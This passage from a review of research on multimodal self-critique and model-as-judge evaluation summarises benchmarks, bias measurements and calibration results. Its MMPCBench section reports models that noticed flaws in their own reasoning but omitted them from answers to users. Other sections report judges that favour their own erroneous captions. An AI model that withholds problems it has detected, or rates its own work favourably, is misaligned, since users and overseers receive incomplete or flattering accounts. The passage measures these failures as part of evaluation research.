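If a step says that a red car is parked to the left of the bus, the questions might be what colour the car is and which side of the bus it is on. If the second answer is "right", the critic has a specific reason to object. With three steps and two questions per step, the procedure needs three calls to write the questions, seven to answer them and one for the critique, while an ordinary critique needs a single call.

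LookBack improved critiques from all four leading models tested, and *VISCO* reports gains of up to 13.5 percent in critique and correction. The gains were smaller on reasoning tasks, which makes sense because no single look at the image can confirm an inference. Some questions also left out necessary context. In one case with four images, the reasoning referred to a blue car in the first image, but the question referred only to "the blue car".

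The questions can also repeat a false claim from the text. A question about the colour of the car assumes there is a car, and models often accept such assumptions, as in Khayatan and colleagues' question about the logo on a cap. LookBack hides the flawed text from the model while it answers the questions, but the model sees that text when it writes them.

### Stronger writers make errors that are harder to find

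The answers in VISCO came from a fixed set of seven models, so most critics judged answers written by other models. The results therefore measure criticism in general and only partly self-criticism. They are also old, as the project's leaderboard in September 2025 still listed only models from 2024, with GPT-4o at the top.

Human annotators have since labelled more recent output. *VisualPRM* (2025) introduced VisualProcessBench, a set of 2,866 solutions to visual maths and science problems. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) counts 26,950 steps in the set, of which annotators marked 7,691 as incorrect. Critics must find every wrong step, not just the first, because newer models sometimes correct their mistakes in later steps. But the solutions come from 2024 models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

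For captions, the best evidence comes from *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026). People checked about 104,000 sentences, most of them from captions by models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found errors in about 16,800. Other models then scored each sentence from 0 to 100 for how well it matched the image. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, which would be 50 percent for guessing.

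Gemini 3 Pro was the best detector, averaging 79.8 percent, followed by GPT-5 at 77.9. GPT-4o, which led in VISCO, scored 65.9. Detectors have improved, but captions have too, which makes the remaining errors harder to find. GPT-5 scored 85.4 percent on sentences from ShareGPT, an older captioner, but 60.4 on sentences from Gemini 3 Pro. No detector scored above 62.2 percent on Gemini 3 Pro's captions. Gemini 3 Pro makes fewer captioning mistakes, and those that remain tend to involve subtle details that other models also misread. Detectors did particularly badly on their own captions, which is a further problem for self-critique.

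The detectors also gave higher scores to sentences from the beginning of a caption, whether those sentences were right or wrong, even though they received each sentence alone, with no information about its position. Saito and colleagues suggest that opening sentences are generic and resemble much of the text in the models' training data. Given a random image, Llama 4's language model even assigned higher probability to false sentences than to true ones. False sentences can apparently be more typical than true ones, as one would expect if a language prior had contributed to them.

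Detectors were weakest on errors about which way something faces and errors in counts. Results on counting were also poor in the revision experiments.

### Inserted errors and the newest critics

Collecting real mistakes from models that seldom make them takes a lot of work, so some researchers insert errors on purpose. These errors may be too easy to spot. In Saito and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini scored 94.6 percent on FOIL, an older set of captions with errors inserted by rule, but only 69.7 percent on real sentences from GPT-4o.

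In *MMErroR*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to make inserted errors more realistic. They had GPT-5 write plausible chains of reasoning about images, each with exactly one mistake. Twenty experts and then a group of linguists reviewed the 10,000 chains and kept 1,997. The critic has to say whether the mistake lies in perceiving the image, applying knowledge, understanding the question or reasoning.

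Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose the right type 66.7 percent of the time, GPT-5.2 64.3 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 61.0 percent. The stronger group of human experts scored 89.5 percent and the weaker group 76.2 percent, about 10 points above the best model. This gap is much smaller than in VISCO, but choosing among four categories is easier than finding and explaining the faulty step.

That test let the models assume that each chain contained an error. When "no error" was also an option, Gemini 3 Pro Preview fell to 61.4 percent, GPT-5.2 to 58.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 55.2. Newer models thus still object too rarely, as the 2024 models did, though this lowers the leaders' scores by only about five or six points. *MMErroR* contains no correct chains, so it can't show how often these models object to sound reasoning.

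The models also did better at diagnosing errors on questions they could answer correctly themselves. This agrees with the results on geometry problems.

*HalluWord* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) covers the most recent models. Six models, most with about 4 billion parameters, answered 1,500 questions about images, and the critics had to identify the individual words that were wrong in those answers. On answers from five of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol had an average F1 score of 70.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 69.4. On answers from the sixth, Qwen3.5-4B, they scored 65.8 and 63.9.

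People did less of the labelling here. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude 5.0 Opus marked the words independently, with the reference answer available, and people reviewed the roughly 17 percent of responses on which the two models disagreed. GPT-6.1 Sol's score therefore partly measures agreement with its own earlier labels, but this advantage was probably small, since Gemini 3.8 Flash did none of the labelling and scored nearly as well. Comparing GPT-6.1 Sol's results with and without the reference answer may be more informative, because the model could not reliably reproduce the labels from the image alone, even though it had helped to write them.

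### When the critique is an essay

Free-form critiques are harder to grade than marks on individual words. *MM-CRITIC* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) collected 4,471 responses to more than 500 kinds of task, from coding to reading charts. Critics judged whether each response was correct and wrote feedback on it. On smaller sets, they also wrote critiques to help correct poor responses and chose the better of two responses.

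In *MM-CRITIC*, people supplied the reference answers. GPT-4o used those answers and a checklist to label the responses and write a reference critique for each one. GPT-4.1 then scored other critiques from 0 to 10, with the reference critique fixed at 8. The benchmark has no human baseline because no person took the test, although Zeng and colleagues describe 8 as the human level.

| Critic | Correct verdicts | Written feedback | Critiques for correction | Better of a medium and a good response |
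|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o4-mini | 90.0% | 7.9 | 6.2 | 65.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% | 8.5 | 7.8 | 71.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.1% | 8.1 | 7.0 | 57.9% |
| GPT-4o | 83.0% | 7.5 | 6.0 | 58.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.8% | 5.9 | 3.0 | 65.8% |

These verdicts look much better than those in VISCO, but they are scored by accuracy rather than F1, so the figures aren't comparable. The last column is perhaps more informative about a refining loop, where the model often has to choose between a decent draft and a slightly better one. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly between a bad response and a good one 93.9 percent of the time, but this fell to 71.6 percent when the choice was between a medium response and a good one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o were not far above chance. As in *HalDec-Bench*, the task becomes harder as the faults become smaller.

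Zeng and colleagues conclude from the lower scores in the third column that critiques for correction are harder to write. The comparison isn't quite fair, because this set excludes good responses, which were the easiest to criticise well in the main test.

Longer written feedback also gets higher scores. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 8.2 and the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 6.9, although their verdicts were about equally accurate, because the smaller model wrote longer critiques. No model with short critiques averaged above 8. A longer critique may well be more thorough, but it doesn't necessarily help a reviser more.

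### Explaining an error and pointing to it

*GAVEL* (Gao, Hashimoto and Saito, 2026) added a requirement that the critic explain what is wrong with a caption and draw a box around the part of the image that proves it. A vague critique cannot easily meet this requirement. The test set has 5,606 sentences, mostly errors from *HalDec-Bench*, and human annotators wrote the reference explanations and drew the reference boxes.

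The score for boxes is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of the same size, one shifted sideways by half its width, score one third. The table shows how often the models' boxes scored at least 0.3 and at least 0.5, along with GPT-5's rating of the models' explanations out of 100.

| Critic | Overlap of 0.3 | Overlap of 0.5 | Explanations | Explanations where the caption was correct |
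|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 34.1% | 17.4% | 70 | 58 |
| GPT-5-mini | 32.5% | 14.7% | 70 | 68 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 30.8% | 22.8% | 62 | 64 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 23.5% | 15.8% | 52 | 76 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15.1% | 12.1% | 54 | 74 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 17.3% | 10.3% | 44 | 82 |

GPT-5's explanations were fairly good by its own rating, but two thirds of its boxes failed to meet even the loose standard. The models' boxes were about the right size on average, so the models were mostly putting them in the wrong place. This could mean that a critic's explanation isn't well grounded in the relevant part of the image, or that GPT-5 detects the evidence but is poor at producing coordinates, a separate skill that Qwen3-VL-30B has learned better. Gao and colleagues did not test people, and two careful annotators would not always draw the same box for an error such as a dog that isn't in the image.

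The last column covers the few captions in which the annotators found nothing wrong. InternVL3.5-8B has the best score there and the worst overall, as expected of a critic that seldom objects. GPT-5 shows the reverse pattern. Critics can miss real errors or object to correct captions, and a benchmark made only of captions with errors will favour critics that object freely.

The results of *VISCO* and *GAVEL* broadly agree that a correct objection often comes with a poor account of the evidence. *VISCO*, *MMErroR* and *GAVEL* all suggest that some critics accept too much. None of these benchmarks has shown a model matching people, although only *VISCO* and *MMErroR* measured human performance.

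### How far people agree

Human labels are not a perfect standard either. For the SHEEP dataset, described in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), annotators highlighted every unsupported passage in answers about images. They were instructed to mark only the minimum number of characters that would have to change. Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026), in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, examined the labels in four languages and found that 80 to 86 percent of the highlighted characters had been marked by only one of the three annotators.

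Some of this disagreement is about where an error begins and ends. If an answer misidentifies a bird and then describes its feathers accurately, one annotator may mark only the name and another the whole description. Annotators also disagree about what the image supports. When an answer correctly inferred the city from a skyline, some annotators marked the statement as a hallucination because nothing in the picture named the place.

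Labeling whole sentences or steps avoids disputes about boundaries. This is one reason Saito and colleagues used sentences for their main test and excluded those that annotators could not judge. Disagreement between annotators still limits what a word-level score can show. When five models examined the SHEEP answers, an average of 2.1 of the three annotators had marked the characters that all five models flagged, compared with 0.5 for characters that only one model flagged. Many of the same cases seem to be doubtful for both models and people.

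### Errors noticed but not reported

The critics discussed so far were told to look for errors. In *MMPCBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models flawed questions without mentioning the flaws. In some, the text contradicted the image or part of the image was missing. One question about the base of the skull came with a geometric diagram. GPT-5.2 confidently named an anatomical structure, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out the mismatch and asked for clarification.

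Three commercial models inserted the flaws. Graduate students then checked them and kept 3,146 questions. A panel of three models graded the responses and agreed with human graders 78 percent of the time on a sample of 180.

On average, the models reported the flaw in 33.2 percent of cases. Qwen3-VL-235B did best with 60.0 percent, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 40.2, Gemini 3 Pro with 37.4 and GPT-5.2 with 28.2. The test included no questions without flaws, so it could not measure false alarms, and Qwen's lead may partly reflect a greater tendency to object. It also had no human baseline. GPT-5.1 gave the most accurate diagnoses when it reported a flaw. Nearly every model had difficulty with flaws visible only in the image.

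For five reasoning models, *MMPCBench* also graded the reasoning that came before the answer. The last column gives the share of flaws noted in the reasoning that were missing from the final answer.

| Model | Flaw noted in reasoning | Flaw reported in answer | Lost on the way |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51% | 40% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51% | 37% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47% | 32% | 37% |
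| GLM-4.6V | 42% | 16% | 63% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision | 44% | 15% | 68% |

The five models detected flaws at similar rates but differed greatly in how often they reported them to the user. The researchers attribute the failures to report flaws to a preference for complying with the request. Some of these failures may be harmless, because a model that corrected the flaw without mentioning it and answered sensibly also counts as having missed it.

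A loop that passes only the critic's final text to the reviser would lose these observations in the same way, and the caption would keep an error the model had already detected. Asking directly for criticism should reduce the loss, because the model would then have to point out faults to comply, but *MMPCBench* did not include such a request for comparison.

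## Scores that models give to their own captions

A critique-and-refine loop can use scores instead of written criticism. The model scores its draft, revises it until the score is high enough, and keeps the version it scored highest. If the model overrates its own captions, it will stop too early. If its scores reflect something other than accuracy, it may keep a less accurate version.

### Separating favour from quality

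Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, directly tested how models score their own captions. They had 12 models each write a one-sentence caption for 4,500 photographs, then had every model score all 54,000 captions from 0 to 100, once with human-written reference captions and once without. This gave 1,296,000 scores. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ten open models with roughly 4 to 28 billion parameters.

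Raw scores can't show whether a model favours its own captions, because a model that rates its own captions highest may have written the best ones. Models also differ in how strictly they score. On a scale from 0 to 1, DeepSeek-VL2 gave an average score of 0.82 and Molmo-7B-D gave 0.49, so a 0.7 is low for DeepSeek-VL2 but high for Molmo-7B-D.

Koyama and colleagues therefore put the average scores in a grid, with a row for each writer and a column for each judge, and standardised it twice. If $s_{ij}$ is the average score that judge j gives to writer i, the two steps are

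$$a_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij} - \text{mean of column } j}{\text{SD of column } j} \qquad b_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij} - \text{mean of row } i}{\text{SD of row } i}$$

SD is the standard deviation. The first step adjusts the scores for each judge's strictness, and the second then adjusts the results for the writer's quality, as the judges collectively see it. A positive $b_{ii}$ means that model i rates its own captions more favourably than the judges do on average.

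This example uses three invented models. Each cell gives the raw score, then the results of the first and second steps.

| Writer | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 80 → 1.22 → −0.71 | 90 → 1.22 → −0.71 | 70 → 1.41 → 1.41 |
| B | 70 → 0 → 0.71 | 80 → 0 → 0.71 | 40 → −0.71 → −1.41 |
| C | 60 → −1.22 → −0.71 | 70 → −1.22 → −0.71 | 40 → −0.71 → 1.41 |

All three judges, including A itself, give A's captions the highest score, but A's self-preference figure is −0.71. C scores its own captions 30 points below A's but still favours itself, because it rates them level with B's while the other judges put them clearly last. B's figure of 0.71 is weaker evidence of self-preference. Judges A and B treat B's captions exactly alike, and the figure is positive only because C rates them lower.

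The second step also discards the size of the disagreement. After the first step, the judges differ by at most 0.19 about A's captions and by 0.52 about C's, yet both rows end with the same three values. The final scores show how much a judge favours a writer relative to the other judges, but not how large that preference is in points.

Another limitation is that the judges' shared opinion defines quality, so a preference common to all 12 models would not count as bias. Work on text-only judges has used outside standards instead. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own responses with separate "gold" judgments. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) uses human labels and a set of control judges, and still finds self-preference in most pairings of a judge with a related writer.

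### Twelve models, twelve positive scores

Every model in Koyama and colleagues' study favoured its own captions, with and without the reference captions. The table gives self-preference scores for seven of the models.

| Model | With references | Without references |
|---|---:|---:|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 2.62 | 0.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.36 | 1.26 |
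| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |

With 12 judges, the highest possible score is about 3.32, the square root of 11. InternVL is close to that maximum, so most of the disagreement about its captions came from its own ratings. But if the other 11 judges nearly agreed, even a modest difference in points could produce such a score.

Qwen2.5-VL has the lowest self-preference score with references (0.49), partly because LLaVA-1.5 scored Qwen's captions so low (−3.25) that it widened the spread of the whole row. Without LLaVA-1.5 among the judges, Qwen's score rises to 0.93. GPT-4o is therefore a better example of mild self-preference, at least when references are available. The second column is closer to a real loop, which has no human captions to consult, and Molmo has the lowest score there, at 0.86.

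In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro described pieces of wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. Most judges scored this caption lower than usual, but Gemini gave it a perfect 1.000, compared with its average of 0.761. DeepSeek-VL2 also gave its own caption a high score after calling a bow a blowgun.

Models also favoured related models. Four of the 12 models use a version of the Qwen language model, and 9 of the 12 scores these four gave one another were positive. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later LLaVA models, with scores of 1.40 and 1.30. One of these reuses LLaVA-1.5's connecting network, and both inherit parts of its training. Using a different model as the critic may therefore help less if it is related to the model that wrote the caption. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favoured each other, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether they share training data.

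These captions were only one sentence long, and the scoring criteria included redundancy and coverage of the main content as well as accuracy. Some of the self-preference may therefore reflect consistency in what a model treats as important in a picture. The study doesn't show whether self-preference would be stronger or weaker for long descriptions, which contain more details to get wrong.

### Likely text and familiar text

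Koyama and colleagues suggest that a model favours its own captions because it assigns them a high probability. A model tends to choose high-probability words when it writes a caption, and it will assign those words a high probability again when it judges the caption. Earlier studies found that text-only judges overrate text to which they assign a high probability. If this also happens with images, a false word from the language prior could raise the score a model gives its own caption.

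The caption study did not test this explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested it on text by comparing a judge's own outputs with others that were about as predictable to it. If predictability were the whole cause, this comparison should have shown no bias. Among the most predictable outputs, the self-preference ratio (1 means no bias) was still 1.48 on a coding test, but only 1.03 on a health test. Self-preference was also stronger when the judge recognised an output as its own. Predictability may be part of the cause, but it doesn't seem to be all of it.

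Self-preference harms a self-critique loop most when a model favours its own wrong outputs. In tests on questions about medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that verifiers preferred their own answers to those of other models, and that this preference was stronger on average when the answers were wrong. Saito and colleagues' finding that detectors did particularly badly on their own captions is consistent with this.

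### How many points the favour is worth

Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured self-preference in *Composition, Not Conversation*. Eleven open models answered questions about images and graded one another's answers against a reference answer. The researchers subtracted two averages from each score, the average the writer received and the average the judge gave, then added back the overall average. They did not divide by the spread, so the result stays in points.

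All 11 models favoured their own outputs, by an average of 2.6 percentage points. The bias ranged from 0.5 points for Ministral-3-8B to 12.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weakest model. Without Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the average would be about 1.6. The judges had the correct answer, which a model checking its own caption lacks, and this probably limited the bias.

The best recent evidence on frontier models concerns videos. *VibeVideoBench* (Diao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write programs that produce videos, then had three panels of models score the results from 1 to 5. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored its own videos 0.16 points higher than the other panels, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored its own 0.20 higher. Gemini 4 Argon showed no clear preference for its own. Part of Flash's 0.16 comes from its general leniency towards weaker systems. Self-preference therefore looks small, though the sample is only three judges.

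Combining several judges can reduce self-preference. Koyama and colleagues combined five of their models, with weights fitted to human ratings of captions. Without references, the individual models' self-preference scores ranged from 0.86 to 3.03, while the ensemble's scores for the same 12 sets of captions ranged from −0.90 to 0.67. These scores measure bias against the judges' shared opinion, and a combination of judges will almost automatically be close to that opinion, so agreement with people is a more demanding test. On that test, the ensemble was not clearly better than GPT-4o alone. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 56.4 (out of 100) on the Nebula caption set, compared with 56.1 for GPT-4o, and 59.0 on the older Flickr8k-Expert set, compared with 61.5.

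Voting did better in Teja and colleagues' study, where the majority vote of the 11 judges agreed with human judgments on 96.0 percent of 400 conversations, compared with 92.5 percent for the best single judge. Their task was simpler, since the judges only had to decide whether an answer matched the reference.

### Detail preferred to accuracy

A judge with no favourites can still reward the wrong quality. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, showed judges a question about an image and two answers, and counted how often they chose the answer that people preferred. They then withheld the image. The Image Reliance Score is the difference:

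$$\text{IRS} = \text{accuracy with the image} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

The judges lost very little when they could not see the image. On the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, which has 7,756 such pairs, the score ranged from −1.0 to 2.9 points across six models. On VL-RewardBench, a harder set, it ranged from 1.9 to 4.0.

This doesn't quite prove that the judges ignore the image. Many pairs may contain an answer that is plainly worse as text, and the image can change individual verdicts without changing the total. Zou and colleagues therefore looked for what the judges were rewarding. They had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair without the image, meaning the one with more explanation, context or detail. On a sample of 100 pairs from each benchmark, people agreed with its choice at least 91 percent of the time. The researchers then split the pairs by whether people had preferred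 the more or the less informative answer. The table gives the judges' accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge in percent.

| Judge | With image | Without image | People preferred the more informative answer | People preferred the less informative answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 65.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 64.9 | 79.9 | 39.3 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3 | 62.5 | 82.2 | 29.3 |
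| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4 | 65.5 | 80.4 | 33.3 |

The difference between the last two columns is the informativeness bias, which is 59.0 points for GPT-4o. People preferred the more informative answer in about 68 percent of the pairs. A rule that always picked that answer without using the image would therefore do about as well as the best of the eight judges tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 67.6 percent.

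In one example, the question asked for the name of a park. One answer correctly said that the image didn't show it. The other gave a name and claimed that it was inscribed on a bench. The model acting as judge chose the invented name, but when asked the question directly, it answered that the name could not be determined. It seems to have had the relevant information but given it too little weight.

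Length explains only part of this. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer with repetition until the two were about equally long, its informativeness bias as a judge fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points. People may also sometimes prefer a short answer because it is concise, in which case the judge's choice isn't an error about the image.

This bias could be a serious problem for a loop that compares a caption with its revision. A good revision often removes a false detail, which makes the caption less informative, so the judge may choose the original. The judge may also favor a revision that adds invented details. Zou and colleagues did not test revisions, but Volcano makes this kind of comparison when it finally chooses between the old and new answers.

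How much a judge needs the image also depends on the task. In *VisionQ* (2026), judges compared the image outputs of computer vision methods. When the images were blank or wrong, every judge's score fell to between 26.9 and 33.0 percent, close to chance. Judges appear to neglect the image mainly when they have text to compare instead. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), for example, one judge approved a calculation after the image containing its numbers had been removed.

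### Correcting the answers before comparing them

In BIRCH, Zou and colleagues' remedy, the judge first corrects both answers against the image and merges them into one text, the anchor. If an answer contains "Boeing 747" but the image shows only that the plane is an airliner, the judge writes "a commercial airliner" in the anchor and notes that the aircraft model is uncertain. The judge then compares the two original answers with the anchor.

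GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66.5 to 75.8 percent. On pairs in which people preferred the less informative answer, it rose from 26.3 to 45.3 percent. All eight judges improved on both benchmarks by about 2.5 to 10 points, and the smallest gains were mostly among weaker models. In a timing test on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, each judgment took 7.5 seconds instead of 3.9.

A simpler version, in which the judge writes its own answer and uses it as the reference, lowered GPT-4o's accuracy to 65.1 percent. The judge caught more false details but also penalised true ones that its own answer had left out. TIGER's image list can also leave out true details.

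The anchor is a revised answer, so its quality is some evidence of how well models revise. GPT-5 gave anchors by Gemini 2.5 Flash an average correctness score of 4.38, compared with 3.10 and 3.21 for the two original answers. Anchors by LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 3.74. These results are encouraging, but GPT-5 may also favor informative text, and a model revising its own caption doesn't usually have a second answer to draw on.

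Much of the bias remains with BIRCH. GPT-4o still chose wrongly in more than half of the pairs where the less informative answer was better. Sometimes an error remained in the anchor, such as 5.2 million instead of 5,200 million. In other cases the anchor was correct, but the judge still preferred the more informative answer.

### Good rankings and unreliable scores

Many loops stop when a score passes a threshold, so the score's value matters as well as how it ranks the answers. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compared three judges' scores with human ratings from 1 to 5, using 5,717 answers from 14 kinds of visual task. The judges matched the human rating exactly 32 to 34 percent of the time and missed it by two or more points 24 to 30 percent of the time.

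To put a range around each score, the researchers used conformal prediction. In its simplest form, this takes a set of answers with known human ratings, measures how far the predictions miss, and finds the distance $\hat q$ that covers 90 percent of the misses. A new prediction $\hat y$ then gets the interval

$$[\hat y - \hat q,\ \hat y + \hat q]$$

and about 90 percent of such intervals will contain the human rating. The researchers' main method is more flexible and allows the width to vary, but the guarantee is the same. The average width was between 2.85 and 3.13, on a scale that is only 4 points wide from end to end. An interval from 1.5 to 4.5 rules out very little.

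A model's scores can rank answers fairly well even when their intervals are too wide to show what rating each answer deserves. Scores from LLaVA-Critic-7B, a model trained to evaluate answers, correlated with human ratings more strongly on chart questions than on any of the other 13 tasks (0.51), but the intervals for chart questions averaged 3.08 points.

The scores also bunched towards the middle. This table shows the average score each judge gave to answers at each human rating, calculated by adding the judge's average error to that rating.

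| Human rating | LLaVA-Critic-7B | Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.73 | 2.98 | 1.89 |
| 2 | 3.21 | 3.13 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 3.79 | 3.34 | 3.23 |
| 4 | 4.10 | 3.65 | 3.85 |
| 5 | 4.26 | 3.96 | 4.13 |

Some bunching is unavoidable because scores can only range from 1 to 5. But if a loop stops at a score of 4, it would often send even the best answers back for revision with Phi-4, since they average slightly less than 4, and risk making them worse. Lowering the threshold to 3 would let through many of the worst answers, which average 2.98. Each judge and task needs its own threshold, calibrated with human ratings.

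Captions may be an easier case. On Polaris, a set of 8,726 captions with ratings averaged over several people, LLaVA-Critic's intervals were 0.68 points wide, about 4.5 times narrower than on the other benchmark. That benchmark had a single annotator for each answer, so some of its uncertainty comes from the human ratings. With a suitable judge, a threshold might therefore work for captions. Phi-4 was unsuitable because its scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with the human ratings on Polaris, compared with 0.91 for LLaVA-Critic. These tests did not have judges score their own captions.

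Combining the score probabilities of all three judges widened the intervals to an average of 3.14, compared with 2.85 for Gemini alone, because the weaker judges added noise. A panel can cancel out individual judges' favouritism and still give imprecise scores.

Judges from late 2026 show a similar pattern on videos. Diao and colleagues' panels ranked nine systems almost exactly as people did (rank correlation 0.98), but agreed with people on only 73 percent of individual pairs. Agreement was 86 percent when the panels' scores differed by at least half a point and 63 percent when they differed by less than 0.2. A caption and its light revision would probably score that close together. When people called both videos in a pair bad, the panels gave those videos an average of 3.81, the same as other videos, so a loop with a fixed threshold would have given no warning.

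### A judge that describes the images first

Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, tried to make a judge use the image by controlling the order of its work. MJ1 compares two responses in five stages:

1. It describes the images in the prompt and in both responses.
2. It lists the claims that each response makes.
3. It checks each claim against its descriptions.
4. It compares the responses on criteria chosen for the task.
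5. It gives each response a score from 1 to 10, with no ties.

MJ1 describes the images first, on the reasoning that attention to image tokens fades as a model writes. Its description is less separate from the responses than in TIGER or LookBack, because both responses are already in its input when it describes the images.

The researchers first trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on examples of such reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of up to 0.2 for correct formatting, 1 for the right verdict and 1 for consistency. To test consistency, they swapped the two responses and the notes about them, then had the model redo the last two stages. The model earned the point only if its preference switched too. Before they added this reward, the model chose the first response about twice as often as the second.

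MJ1 scored 77.0 percent on Multimodal RewardBench 2, which has 4,000 pairs, many of them generated or edited images. The untrained base model scored 58.5, GPT-5 72.2 and Gemini 3 Pro 76.3. MJ1 beat Gemini 3 Pro on the image generation and editing tasks. It trailed on visual reasoning (76.4 to 79.5), the part closest to checking an answer against a picture, and on responses that mix text and images (73.5 to 76.4).

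The ablations explain only a little of the improvement. On the untrained base model, the five-stage prompt raised accuracy from 62.4 to 66.2 percent on image editing and from 53.4 to 55.1 percent on visual reasoning. Each test had 500 pairs, so the second gain is eight or nine pairs and could be chance. When the researchers gave the untrained model the wrong images or a grey square, its accuracy fell almost to chance, so it was already using the images. Its verdicts were least consistent when it had the wrong images, probably because accurate descriptions of the wrong scene contradicted the responses.

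Training added about 19 points on both kinds of task, far more than the prompt did. Kumar, Feng and Tang did not train a version without the opening descriptions or without the consistency reward, so the 19 points could come mostly from practice on 70,000 labelled comparisons.

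## Tests that change or remove the image

Removing the image is one way to test whether a check uses it. Wu and colleagues did this with models choosing among their own answers, and Zou and colleagues did it with judges for their Image Reliance Score. Average accuracy barely changed in either case, perhaps because the text often made the better answer obvious. A more direct test keeps the text fixed and changes the image so that the correct verdict changes. A model that compares the text with the image should then change its verdict too.

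### Swapping the image halfway through an answer

*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called VisualSwap. The model reasons about an image and reaches an answer. The researchers then replace the image with a similar one that has a different answer, append "Wait, let me check the figure again" to the model's reasoning, and let the model continue. In one pair, the first figure shows an angle of 60 degrees and the second an angle of 50. A model that rechecks the image should detect that its reasoning no longer matches the figure. The model processes the whole input again after the swap, so the only trace of the first image is what the model wrote about it.

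The 800 image pairs come in equal numbers from MathVista, MathVerse, MathVision and MMMU-Pro, four sets of questions that mostly require reading a figure precisely. Annotators used an image generator to change a detail that the answer depends on and kept both versions at the same resolution. Five volunteers looked at 50 pairs each and found every difference.

The table gives accuracy in percent for 15 open models. Six of them come in an instruct version, trained to follow instructions, and a reasoning version. OpenVLThinker and VL-Rethinker are reasoning variants of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

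| Model | Instruct, no swap | Instruct, swap | Reasoning, no swap | Reasoning, swap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.1 | 46.6 | 76.0 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 70.5 | 49.6 | 81.1 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.6 | 61.8 | 84.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 81.1 | 61.3 | 88.8 | 34.1 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B | 63.3 | 29.0 | 79.9 | 19.6 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 48.4 | 21.4 | 69.8 | 27.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.6 | 29.4 | – | – |
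| OpenVLThinker-7B | – | – | 50.4 | 28.6 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | – | – | 56.8 | 27.5 |

Every model did much worse after the swap. Harder images can't explain the drop, because the models' scores on the two images differed by at most 6.3 points when they saw each one separately. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-235B scored 88.8 and 84.4 percent on the separate images and 34.1 percent after the swap. The paper is inconsistent about which of the first two scores belongs to which image, but the drop is at least 50 points either way.

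Reasoning versions lost more accuracy than instruct versions in every family. Shi and colleagues call them nearly three times as vulnerable, but that holds only for the three larger Qwen3-VL models. Larger reasoning models were not more robust. The 8B and 235B reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL both got about a third of the answers right after the swap, although the 235B version had started 13 points higher. The larger instruct model scored better after the swap than the smaller one, but it had also started higher, so its loss was only slightly smaller, at 19.9 points compared with 22.5.

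The 235B reasoning model was also less accurate after the swap when the input contained more of its earlier reasoning. Its accuracy averaged 67.5 percent with the first quarter of that text, about 41 percent with three quarters, and 34.1 percent with all of it. The first quarter would seldom include a final answer, so the model's early reading of the figure was probably enough to mislead it. In 72 of the 80 cases where the model was wrong both before and after the swap, it repeated the same mistake.

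Remarks like the added sentence appeared in 87 to 97 percent of the answers from the four models examined, although a prompt encouraged the instruct versions to write them. Swapping the image at such a remark, where the model had written one itself, left accuracy at about 35 percent for both reasoning models. For the instruct models, it lowered accuracy from 46.6 to 34.9 percent at 8B and from 61.3 to 53.1 percent at 235B.

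The models also often missed the change in a separate test where the second image was unrelated to the first. The 235B reasoning model noticed it only 35.6 percent of the time, and its 8B counterpart 53.1 percent.

### A request from the user

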